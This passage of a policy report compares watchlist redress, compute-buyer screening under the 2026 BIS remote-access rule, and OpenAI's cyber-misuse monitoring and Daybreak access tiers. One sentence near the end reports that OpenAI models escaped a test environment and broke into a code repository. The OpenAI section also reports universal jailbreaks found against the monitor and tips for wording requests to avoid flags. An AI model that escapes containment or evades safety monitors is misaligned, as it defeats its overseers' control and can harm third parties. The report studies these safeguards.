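The rise of Islamic State over the same years produced many real suspects, so the list's growth does not prove error. Audits are better evidence. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general tested 105 records that had already been through the screening center's quality checks, and found errors or inconsistencies in 38 percent. A second audit, in 2009, examined the FBI's own nominations. In 15 percent of the terrorism investigations sampled, agents had failed to nominate a subject as FBI policy required. They had never removed the subject from the list in 8 percent of the closed cases, and had missed the deadline for removal in 72 percent. Both audits are old, and they tested whether agents followed the rules rather than whether the people listed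 were dangerous.

GAO has more recent figures, from travellers who complained. US persons sent about 20,000 inquiries to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme between December 2021 and September 2023, and 289 of these related to the watchlist. Of those, 21 came from people whom screeners had confused with someone else, and 268 came from people who were on the list. The government removed 88 of the 268 from the list and moved 9 to a less restrictive part of it, so a complaint changed the outcome for 36 percent of them.

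That is not an error rate for the whole list, because people who complain are probably more likely to be innocent than people who don't, and the government sometimes removes people it had good reason to list at the time. If the figure of 6,000 Americans is roughly the right comparison, fewer than one in twenty of those listed complained during those 22 months. Nobody has published how many of the others would have been removed if they had complained.

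### A form filled in backwards

Rahinah Ibrahim was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. In January 2005, when she arrived at San Francisco airport for a flight, police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. She was allowed to fly home the next day. The State Department then revoked her visa, and she could not return to finish her work. When she applied for redress, the government sent a letter that did not say whether she was on any list.

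Ibrahim sued, and late in 2013, nearly nine years after her arrest, the reason for it came out. In November 2004, an FBI agent had filled in a nomination form that asked him to tick the lists on which she should *not* appear. He ticked the lists he wanted her on instead, which put her on the No Fly List by mistake. Judge William Alsup, who ruled in her favour in *Ibrahim v. DHS* in 2014, compared the error to a surgeon "amputating the wrong digit".

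The government conceded at trial that she was not a threat to national security. It had taken her off the No Fly List long before, but Alsup found that she had been on the main watchlist since 2009 under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion standard. He ordered the government to correct the effects of the agent's mistake in all its records. The government could have cleared up the No Fly entry quickly by showing her the form in 2005, but it spent years arguing that it could not tell her anything.

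### Notice, reasons and appeal

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive a person of liberty without due process of law. Due process usually means that the government tells the person what it has done and why, and lets them respond before someone who can change the decision. Courts decide how much of this the government owes by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision and how much a better one would reduce that risk, and the burden a better procedure would place on the government.

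The first big test of the No Fly List was *Latif v. Holder*, brought by thirteen people, several of them US military veterans. EPIC's *FBI Watchlist* dates the two main rulings to August 2013 and June 2014. In the first, Judge Anna Brown held that the Constitution protects the plaintiffs' interest in travelling abroad by air. In the second, she held that the redress process was unconstitutional. The government replied to travellers who wrote in, but it neither confirmed nor explained a listing, so they could not know what evidence to send. Brown ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list, give them reasons they could respond to, and consider their answers. She allowed it to withhold some information case by case for national security.

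The government changed the process in 2015, and a federal appeals court accepted the new version in 2019. A US person turned away by an airline can now ask for confirmation of No Fly status and, "where possible", the reasons. The head of the Transportation Security Administration decides the final appeal. In the 22 months it studied, GAO counted nine people who asked for more information. By the end of that period, one had been downgraded and the other eight were still waiting. One person used the final appeal and stayed on the list.

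*Elhady v. Kable* was about the larger watchlist, which carries milder restrictions. The plaintiffs were 23 US citizens who said they suffered long detentions and searches whenever they crossed the border or went through an airport. A district judge ruled for them in 2019. In 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that delays and extra screening did not take away a liberty that the Constitution protects. It also rejected their claim of damage to reputation, because the government had not told the public that they were on the list. The secrecy that kept them from contesting the listing therefore also helped to defeat their claim. In practice, the right to notice and reasons depends on how severe the restriction is, so someone banned from flying may get both while someone searched for hours on every trip gets neither.

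*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned whether the government could end a lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the No Fly List. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that the FBI put him on the list after he refused to inform on members of his religious community (Dorsey & Whitney, 2024). The government removed him in 2016 and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court did not (Justia, 2024). The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that his case could continue. The government had promised not to relist him based on "currently available information", which left it free to relist him for doing the same things again (Howe, 2024). The Court did not decide whether the listing had been lawful.

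The ruling matters because removal during a lawsuit is not unusual. When someone who has already filed a redress inquiry also sues, the screening center asks the agencies involved to send any updates within 10 days, and this sometimes leads to removal. Before *Fikre*, that could mean no court ever examined the original decision to list the plaintiff.

### The government's case for secrecy

The government's main argument is that telling people they are on the list would help the guilty ones. A suspect who knows about an investigation can destroy evidence or change his habits, and the reasons for the listing may reveal an informant or a phone tap. In *Fikre*, according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*, the government warned that letting such suits continue could force it to disclose classified information, but it did not persuade the Court.

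The argument for secrecy is good when a suspect has noticed nothing, but much weaker when an airline has just turned someone away at the gate, because that person can guess their status. The government has confirmed No Fly status to some US persons since 2015, so it evidently does not consider every disclosure too dangerous. It has a better case for withholding the reasons for a listing, because even a short summary can reveal who supplied the information.

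Officials also say that the list works, and an old Terrorist Screening Center web page calls it "one of the most effective counterterrorism tools" the government has. This is hard to check, because there is no way to observe what someone kept off a plane would have done on it. Individual cases do show that the list can help with arrests. Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square in May 2010. Two days later he was able to board a plane to Dubai because the airline had not checked the latest No Fly update, but border officers saw his name on the passenger list and arrested him before take-off.

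The case of Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, also shows how little a listing predicts. He was reportedly on the watchlist while the FBI investigated him (Congressional Research Service, 2016). The FBI closed the case and took him off, as its rules required. Keeping him on would not by itself have stopped him from buying a gun, and keeping everyone on the list after their cases closed would have repeated the failure that the inspector general criticized in 2009.

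Outside checks on the system have weakened since the oversight board published its report in January 2025. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) describes how the Trump administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members within weeks. *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (Nextgov, 2026) reported that only one member was left by April 2026. GAO made 24 recommendations to the agencies in March 2025, and by August they had carried out one. The 23 still open included a yearly review of the US persons whom the NCTC had nominated, and time limits for answering people who ask to come off the list.

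## Checks on buyers of cloud computing power

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme for screening compute buyers draws on both the checks banks run on customers and government lists. Nearly all the customers it covers are companies, and so few buy enough compute to matter that a provider can examine each one. But the provider mostly learns who the customer is and how much it could do, and rarely what it intends.

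### Egan and Heim's scheme

In 2023 US law did not require cloud providers to verify who was renting their advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed requiring these checks from the big cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The scheme could also be extended to hardware sellers and to technology companies that train models in their own data centres. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run it.

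The duty would begin at a threshold, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations a customer's chips perform. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the amount used to train the leading models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of projects would have reached the threshold. The government would review it regularly, and might lower it as better algorithms got more out of the same chips or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

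Providers can apply the threshold without looking at a customer's data, because they bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert easily into operations. A provider would get warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that it could start its checks in time, and would cut off any customer who reached the threshold unverified. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either a tiny fraction of the threshold or far more than it. They concede that a project's total use can be two to four times what the final training run needs, since developers experiment first, so a company whose final run needed only a third of the threshold could still cross it.

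Besides the company's documents, the provider would record each beneficial owner's date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It would ask for a short description of what the compute was for, and check whether the customer was renting any of it out to others.

Providers would report to the government any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile. The government would write the profile, but Egan and Heim list factors it could use. A few are nearly conclusive, such as being on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that US firms need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Others are much weaker: an IP address in a country of concern, a senior manager with a post at a research institute there, funding from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models needed. Every leading AI company would also match the last factor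 each time it started work on a bigger model.

More customers would be reported than refused service. Egan and Heim want to bar firms on the Entity List from compute above the threshold unless they have a licence. Regulators could also order a provider to stop serving a customer who broke the scheme's rules, and a customer who could not explain its funding might lose access. A report would not by itself cut anyone off, but Egan and Heim set out no way for a customer to learn of a report or contest it, which is also one of the worst features of the banking system.

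They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. The US government cannot take back or control a chip once it has been shipped to China, whereas a provider can switch off a rented chip at any moment and always knows how much the customer is using. They also worried that a ban would push Chinese firms to build their own industry or rent elsewhere, and the US would lose the revenue and the ability to monitor their use.

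### How few buyers qualify

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, provisionally used 10^26 operations as the size of training run that the government should hear about. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of that period, manages around 4×10^14 operations a second in practice, or about 40 percent of its maximum. A run of that size therefore takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

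To finish in ninety days, or 2,160 hours, a company needs roughly 32,000 chips running day and night. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million. Egan and Heim point out that even orders in the tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which already checks whether the customer can pay.

Suppose 60 customers a year place orders of this size, and two of them are fronts for organizations barred from buying. (Both numbers are invented.) If each review takes one employee two working weeks, the provider needs fewer than three full-time reviewers. If the reviews catch both fronts and wrongly flag one in ten of the other customers, they flag about six innocent companies. Their precision is then around 25 percent, compared with 0.09 percent for the chatbot classifier in the earlier example. At 25 percent, it seems defensible to hold a flagged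 order for a week while the company sends its accounts, but not to refuse it outright.

A cloud provider has less reason than a bank to drop a customer who looks risky, because refusing this order would lose it $140 million. Filing a report costs almost nothing by comparison. Providers would therefore probably report risky customers freely but rarely refuse them, unless the penalty for serving the wrong customer is very large.

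### What a provider can see without reading the content

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what a cloud provider can learn about a customer's work, mostly from records it already keeps. Billing records show how many chips the customer rented, of what type and for how long, and these details are hard for the customer to falsify. Providers also measure power consumption and traffic between machines, and some record how heavily each chip is used.

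A provider can use the bill alone to calculate the most compute any single project could have used. Someone who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days gets at most about 2.6×10^24 operations, even at the chips' full advertised speed. That is under 3 percent of 10^26, so the provider can rule out a run of that size without asking the customer anything, and few weak signals let a provider clear innocent customers so easily.

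Identifying the kind of job the chips are doing is harder. In 2024 a frontier training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchanged data with each other in regular patterns and had little contact with the internet. A model answering the public's questions produces different traffic. Software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Researchers studying other kinds of heavy computing got similar results from power consumption alone.

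Heim and colleagues doubt that these results would hold up in a commercial data centre. The researchers who produced the results had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. A customer who wanted to disguise a training run could alter its pattern, though this would probably slow it down. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. At that rate, there would be about three mistakes among 60 honest customers, which staff could sort out by telephone. The process they suggest therefore starts with the few hardware set-ups that could train a frontier model. The provider verifies those customers, asks them to declare what they are doing, runs the software to check the declaration, and follows up where the result is unclear.

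The provider cannot see the code or the data, so it may know that a customer is training a large model without knowing what the model is for. With more development, confidential computing might let customers prove particular facts, such as that they did not train a model mainly on biological sequences, without revealing anything else.

### Capacity, identity and intent

The signals in these proposals are evidence about three different things, and a provider that confuses them will overestimate how much it knows.

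| Signal | What it bears on | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Total use near the threshold | Capacity | The customer develops AI |
| Thousands of chips on a fast network | Capacity | Scientific computing, or an ordinary commercial model |
| Usage pattern typical of training | Capacity | The customer is training a lawful model |
| Name on a restricted list | Identity | Another company has a similar name |
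| Owners or managers with ties to a country of concern | Identity | Migration, or an academic career |
| IP address in such a country | Identity | A branch office or a travelling employee |
| Unclear source of funds | Identity | Investors who value privacy |
| Order too large for the stated project | Intent, weakly | Failed runs, or stockpiling of scarce chips |
| Usage that does not match the declaration | Intent, weakly | A change of plan, or a software error |
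| Orders split among several providers | Intent, weakly | Price, or insurance against outages |

Capacity signals are the most reliable because they come from the provider's own meters, but every serious AI company produces them. A confirmed match with a restricted list is strong evidence of a customer's legal status, which may be all an export rule requires. The other identity signals fit many people who have done nothing wrong.

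Nothing in the table is direct evidence of intent to cause harm. The last three signals show at most that a customer's behaviour does not match what it has said. For example, a small company might say it is adapting an existing model to answer customers' emails, then order 5,000 chips for three months. It may be hiding a training run, but it may also have had several runs fail, or have booked extra chips because it feared none would be left in the spring. Even if it is hiding a training run, it is most likely hiding it from competitors. The provider has good reason to ask about the order, but little reason to refuse service.

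### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a much broader scheme. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have made US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, with no minimum amount of compute. It was aimed mainly at foreign hackers, who can rent a US server, attack someone from it, and move to another before investigators catch up. A provider could have applied for an exemption if it ran a good enough programme against abuse.

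The size of the order mattered only for the second duty. Under that duty, a provider would have had to tell the department when it knew of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, even if it did not suspect anyone of planning an attack. The report would have named the customer and described the training run.

Resellers were a known weak point, because a foreign firm that buys US cloud services and resells them may never ask who its customers are. The proposal would have required US providers to make foreign resellers verify customers' identities and report large training runs, and to stop supplying resellers that would not report.

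The proposal also included "special measures", which would have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts. One version applied to a foreign person with a pattern of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of selling them for that purpose. The other applied to a whole country, if there were reasonable grounds to conclude that a significant number of people there did either. The department would investigate first in both cases. But under the country version, a dentist's office could lose its server because of what others in the country had done, regardless of any evidence about the dentist.

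BIS had asked for views in 2021, before drafting the rule, and received 21 comments. Commenters generally supported verifying identities, but some predicted that skilled attackers would get round the checks, leaving the burden mostly on honest customers. Most commenters worried about cost. Providers collected no standard set of facts about customers and usually asked for only an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters warned that special measures would drive customers to foreign providers.

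The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objected to the 2024 text. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) noted that the government had declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015 but had still published little about how attackers used US cloud services. Without that evidence, nobody outside government could judge whether identity checks would help. ITIF also feared that foreign customers would see the scheme as US government interference, whether or not it was.

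Heim and colleagues objected instead that the scheme left out Americans. If the worry is dangerous models and not only foreign rivals, American customers need checking as much as foreign ones.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. That removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The revocation did not affect the identity checks, which were based on a separate order Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, but the department appears never to have finished that half of the rule either. By late 2026 the government had turned its attention to Chinese companies that rented American chips in other countries.

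### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies used the rental gap that Egan and Heim had described, and data centres in South-East Asia bought chips to serve them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers, far out of proportion to their economies. *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, from the Polish technology site Telepolis.pl, relays a Wall Street Journal investigation into INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly got access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a deal worth around $100 million. The operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

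BIS had long advised that providing computing power was a service and therefore not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It had not cleared the Senate by November 17, when ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that Nvidia was warning customers about it.

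BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, without waiting for the Senate. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives November 19, 2026 as the effective date. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries anywhere. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already served such companies got 90 days to obtain a licence.

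"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore covers a good deal of business unrelated to frontier training. Egan and Heim's case for individual review depended on a high threshold and a short list of customers, so it is somewhat weaker under the new rule.

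The standard for what a supplier knows is higher on paper than in practice. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which is well above reasonable suspicion. But a supplier has to ask the data centre about its customers. BIS guidance already treated a mismatch between an order and the buyer's business as a red flag. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new red flag, which is raised when a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. The supplier must resolve it before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and reads the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a violation. On either reading, a data centre that doesn't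 answer can be left without its chips, even if a confidentiality clause is the reason.

The rule applies regardless of a buyer's intent. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese arms maker face the same licence requirement if their data centre gives them enough compute, and BIS considers the differences between them only when it reviews their applications. A June 2026 order on users of Claude also concerned whether they were foreign. A company can present its case in its licence application, whereas someone on the No Fly List can do so only after being turned away. The rule's only exception based on purpose is for data centres that provide the compute solely for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

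BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely than most to pass them on. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Sending the chips to a Malaysian university requires a licence because of its location, even if the university has no Chinese customers.

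BIS may not have the power to do all of this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. BIS also claims that an older rule already barred suppliers from exporting chips to a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the compute. It advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "significant but contestable". Nvidia has adopted a similar limit and would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live, citing CNBC. A data centre with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, while being far over the BIS threshold.

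Nobody can yet say how often the rule blocks the wrong customer. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

### Ways round a compute threshold

A customer who needs 10^26 operations could buy a quarter of them from each of four providers. Each provider would see less than half of the threshold, so Egan and Heim's first warning would never go off. This is another form of structuring, but it is harder with chips than with cash because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, and developers want them in one tightly connected cluster. A customer could avoid that problem by splitting the project into smaller ones that run separately, if the work allows it.

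Providers could catch split orders by comparing customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. The November 2026 rule deals with splitting by adding up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share work as a single system. If two unlinked data centres each rented 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, both would seem to stay under the threshold.

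Shell companies are probably the bigger weakness. A well-funded front can have a registered office, a website and even a real project. Heim and colleagues recommend borrowing the most thorough bank checks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. A provider could afford this for 60 customers but not for 60,000. A restricted company can also pay an unrestricted one to train a model for it. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore advises providers to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing, as well as who signed the contract, but providers have few ways of catching an intermediary that lies.

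Customers can also go to a provider that US law does not reach. Egan and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were large enough for a big training run. US technology companies owned most of them, but nobody knew how many held AI chips. Egan and Heim wanted other governments to adopt matching rules, partly because strict checks in one country would send customers elsewhere. The 2026 rule instead applies to American chips wherever they are. It does not cover a data centre full of Chinese chips, so a determined buyer could still use one, though at a higher cost because, according to Telepolis.pl, those chips are slower and use more power than Nvidia's.

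Companies that own their chips don't need a seller. This matters because the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or their close partners. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its own use internal. But the company would then be checking itself, and its staff would have to report their employer's biggest project. Egan and Heim thought that extending the scheme to in-house computing would probably require a new presidential order.

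Screening buyers by compute could stop working as AI models need less of it. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, an illustrative rate. After five years, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes about 3×10^24, which is roughly 1,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 32,000. If the government leaves the threshold alone, dangerous models will fall below it. If it lowers the threshold, thousands of ordinary businesses may come into the scheme, which would reduce the base rate and leave staff unable to telephone everyone the software flags.

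Some dangerous work already uses far less compute than any workable threshold. Egan and Heim acknowledge that specialized models relevant to biological and chemical weapons need relatively little compute, and they leave those to other safeguards. They also leave aside the compute needed to run a finished model. Someone who wants a finished model's help with a cyberattack only has to open an account with the company that runs it, without renting any chips.

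## Cyber-misuse monitoring and verified access at OpenAI

OpenAI began monitoring users' requests more strictly on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. A model at that level can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit serious security holes by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but added the safeguards because it could not rule it out.

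### From a prompt to a weaker model

Attackers and defenders do much the same work. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and these testers scan networks and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security hole) just as attackers do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may want to patch the holes or to use them.

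OpenAI sorts cyber requests by risk. Low-risk work includes teaching and ordinary coding that someone could conceivably misuse. High-risk "dual-use" work includes complex exploitation and large-scale scanning, provided it stops short of theft or damage. OpenAI prohibits harmful actions, such as writing working malware or stealing passwords from someone else's system.

A fast classifier checks whether each conversation relates to cybersecurity. If it does, a slower AI model reads it and assigns it a category. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it rerouted some high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills. It also counted strikes against each account and had experts review the serious cases. OpenAI could then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it.

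In its developer guide *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI told users who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex that they could regain it by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a new scheme based on an identity check. Willison (2026), in *14th April 2026*, describes the check as a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes. At this stage, any logged-in user had the model's full cyber capabilities by default, and OpenAI asked for identification only from those who used them heavily for high-risk work. Users could therefore verify their identity to clear themselves after being flagged, whereas most trusted access schemes require verification before granting the capability.

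Switching a user to a weaker model is a mild response, but the user may not notice it. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, a paying customer described noticing on February 12 that Codex had become slow and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logs and saw that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI was still adding notices to its apps at the time, according to a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Another user complained in that thread of "false triggers". A bug reportedly caused some of the wrong flags that month, and OpenAI seems to have fixed it. But the Hacker News customer later wrote that the rerouting had come back, even though they had passed the identity check.

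After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user joined Trusted Access or the restriction was lifted, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI recognized that joining would not suit everyone and said it planned, in most cases, to check individual requests instead of accounts.

The difference matters a lot to heavy users. Suppose a developer sends 4,000 requests a month and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. (Both numbers are made up.) The developer can expect four wrong flags. If they fall at random, the chance of at least one is

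$$1 - 0.999^{4000} \approx 98\%$$

If a single flag rerouted an entire account, nearly every developer like this would lose the better model at some point in the month. If only the flagged requests were rerouted, the same developer would get four worse answers. Requiring several flags before acting on an account helps, but someone who works on login systems all day will still collect wrong flags much faster than someone who lays out web pages.

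Checks on single requests can miss an intrusion that an attacker has split into many harmless-looking steps. OpenAI found that the most serious cyber risk is best assessed over a whole campaign of activity, which only a record of the account would show. The company still had account-level penalties in November 2026, at least for businesses.

### How often the monitor is wrong

OpenAI says that legitimate work may occasionally trigger its safeguards, which it expects to affect only "a very small portion of traffic". It gives no false-positive rate for ordinary use.

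The closest figures come from a deliberately hard test in OpenAI's system card. It used borderline requests and some that an earlier version of the monitor had misclassified, and cybersecurity experts labelled each one. On users' prompts, the monitor caught 77.8 percent of the high-risk or harmful cases with a precision of 37.1 percent, or about 1.7 wrong flags for every right one. On the model's responses, it caught 88.8 percent with a precision of 24.1 percent, or about three wrong flags for every right one. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch as much as possible.

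These figures do not give a false-positive rate, even for the test, because that also depends on the share of test cases that really were high-risk. Call that share *s*, the proportion caught *R* and the precision *P*:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = R \times \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

If a tenth of the test prompts were high-risk, the monitor wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the others, and if a fifth were high-risk, it wrongly flagged about 33 percent. The false-positive rate is surely far lower on everyday coding, since most of it looks nothing like an attack. But high-risk requests are also rarer there, so the share of flags that are correct could be higher or lower than in the test.

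A bigger problem with reading 37.1 percent as the chance that a flagged user intends harm is that the monitor flags high-risk work regardless of who is doing it. If a penetration tester writes an exploit for a client, flagging her counts as correct, even though she is exactly the kind of customer OpenAI wants to help. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of harmful intent than the published precision suggests, and possibly much weaker.

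Complaints give some idea of what the monitor flags by mistake. Vaughan collected GitHub reports of flags on a machine-learning competition entry and on a download tool that used the developer's own browser cookies. In April 2026, a user was flagged while tidying up the interface of their own software, without any security-related prompts. OpenAI's staff thanked the user and said the report would help them tune the classifier. Dozens of such reports show that these errors happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many users didn't report a flag or never noticed it.

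The monitor also misses some prohibited content. Testers working for OpenAI spent 2,151 hours looking for content it had missed and found 132 confirmed cases. Others spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past the safeguards, and found six that worked on every test request. The UK's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 78 percent of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

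OpenAI noted that its more skilled testers found jailbreaks faster, so the monitor is probably best at catching clumsy attackers and honest people who are not trying to get past it. To help honest developers get past it, Vaughan advises them to explain that they want to fix the weaknesses they find and to add a note to the project saying that it has no offensive purpose, though a criminal can add the same note.

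### The API rules in November 2026

Many businesses build OpenAI's models into their products through a programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rules for models rated High or the level above it, Critical. If suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and further requests return an error labelled "cyber_policy".

OpenAI does not disclose the thresholds. An attacker who knew them could stay just below them, as people do with the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash deposits. But without that information, an honest customer cannot tell how close they are to a suspension, or what to do differently after one.

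How many people lose access depends on whether the business tells OpenAI which user sent each request. For example, an online coding school might pass on questions from 5,000 students. If it attaches a unique identifier to each student's requests, OpenAI can suspend only the student who set off the safeguards. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole school, and the other 4,999 students would lose access too. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings before suspending an individual user, but not before suspending an organisation, where a mistake does far more damage.

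OpenAI does not keep the prompts of customers who have Zero Data Retention. It also blocks individual suspicious requests from these customers, sometimes halfway through an answer, presumably because its staff could not read them later. These customers can lose access altogether if they exceed the thresholds.

A suspension lasts seven days, and a customer who needs access sooner can contact support. This is better than the bank and watchlist systems because the customer gets an error immediately and knows when the suspension should end. But OpenAI gives no deadline for answering an appeal, so the suspension could end before the customer gets a reply. Losing access for the full week would disrupt the coding school and could be disastrous for a security team in the middle of an attack. "Potentially suspicious" activity is weak evidence for imposing that risk on any customer.

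### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI soon used Trusted Access for Cyber to distribute stronger tools as well as to clear flags. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on April 14, announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less and can look for security holes in finished software without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. Three weeks after the April announcement, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a successor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, in limited preview.

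In August OpenAI divided the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for jobs such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for authorized vulnerability research and for testing whether exploits really work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Red as covering offensive tasks too. By November OpenAI had the following requirements:

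| Access | Main requirements | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | No cyber verification | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue, for an individual | Identity check, minimum age of 18, paid plan, hardware security key | Fewer refusals from some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Separate approval | Specialist models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red approval, further approval for this model, requests only from listed internet addresses | OpenAI's strongest cyber model |

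A hardware security key is a small device that the user needs to sign in. It protects verified accounts from thieves, who would want them because they could exploit the owner's good reputation.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers on November 5, 2026, and planned to extend access to every approved Red customer within weeks. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch's figure of $1.2 million for the Linux project, or about $1,300 per vulnerability. A criminal group could afford that, so OpenAI has good reason to be careful about who gets the model.

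A model may exceed its instructions even when the customer is honest, so checking customers is not enough. In the summer, OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment and broke into an online code repository. The GPT-6 Cyber release therefore added monitoring of the model's behaviour.

### Refused after passing the identity check

An applicant can pass the identity check and still fail verification. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Persona had accepted their identity documents, but OpenAI's site kept showing that it couldn't verify them or that their account was ineligible. Anthropic had immediately accepted the same person into its similar scheme. An OpenAI staff member replied that the company could not override or explain the result, and that it allowed no retries or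 appeals.

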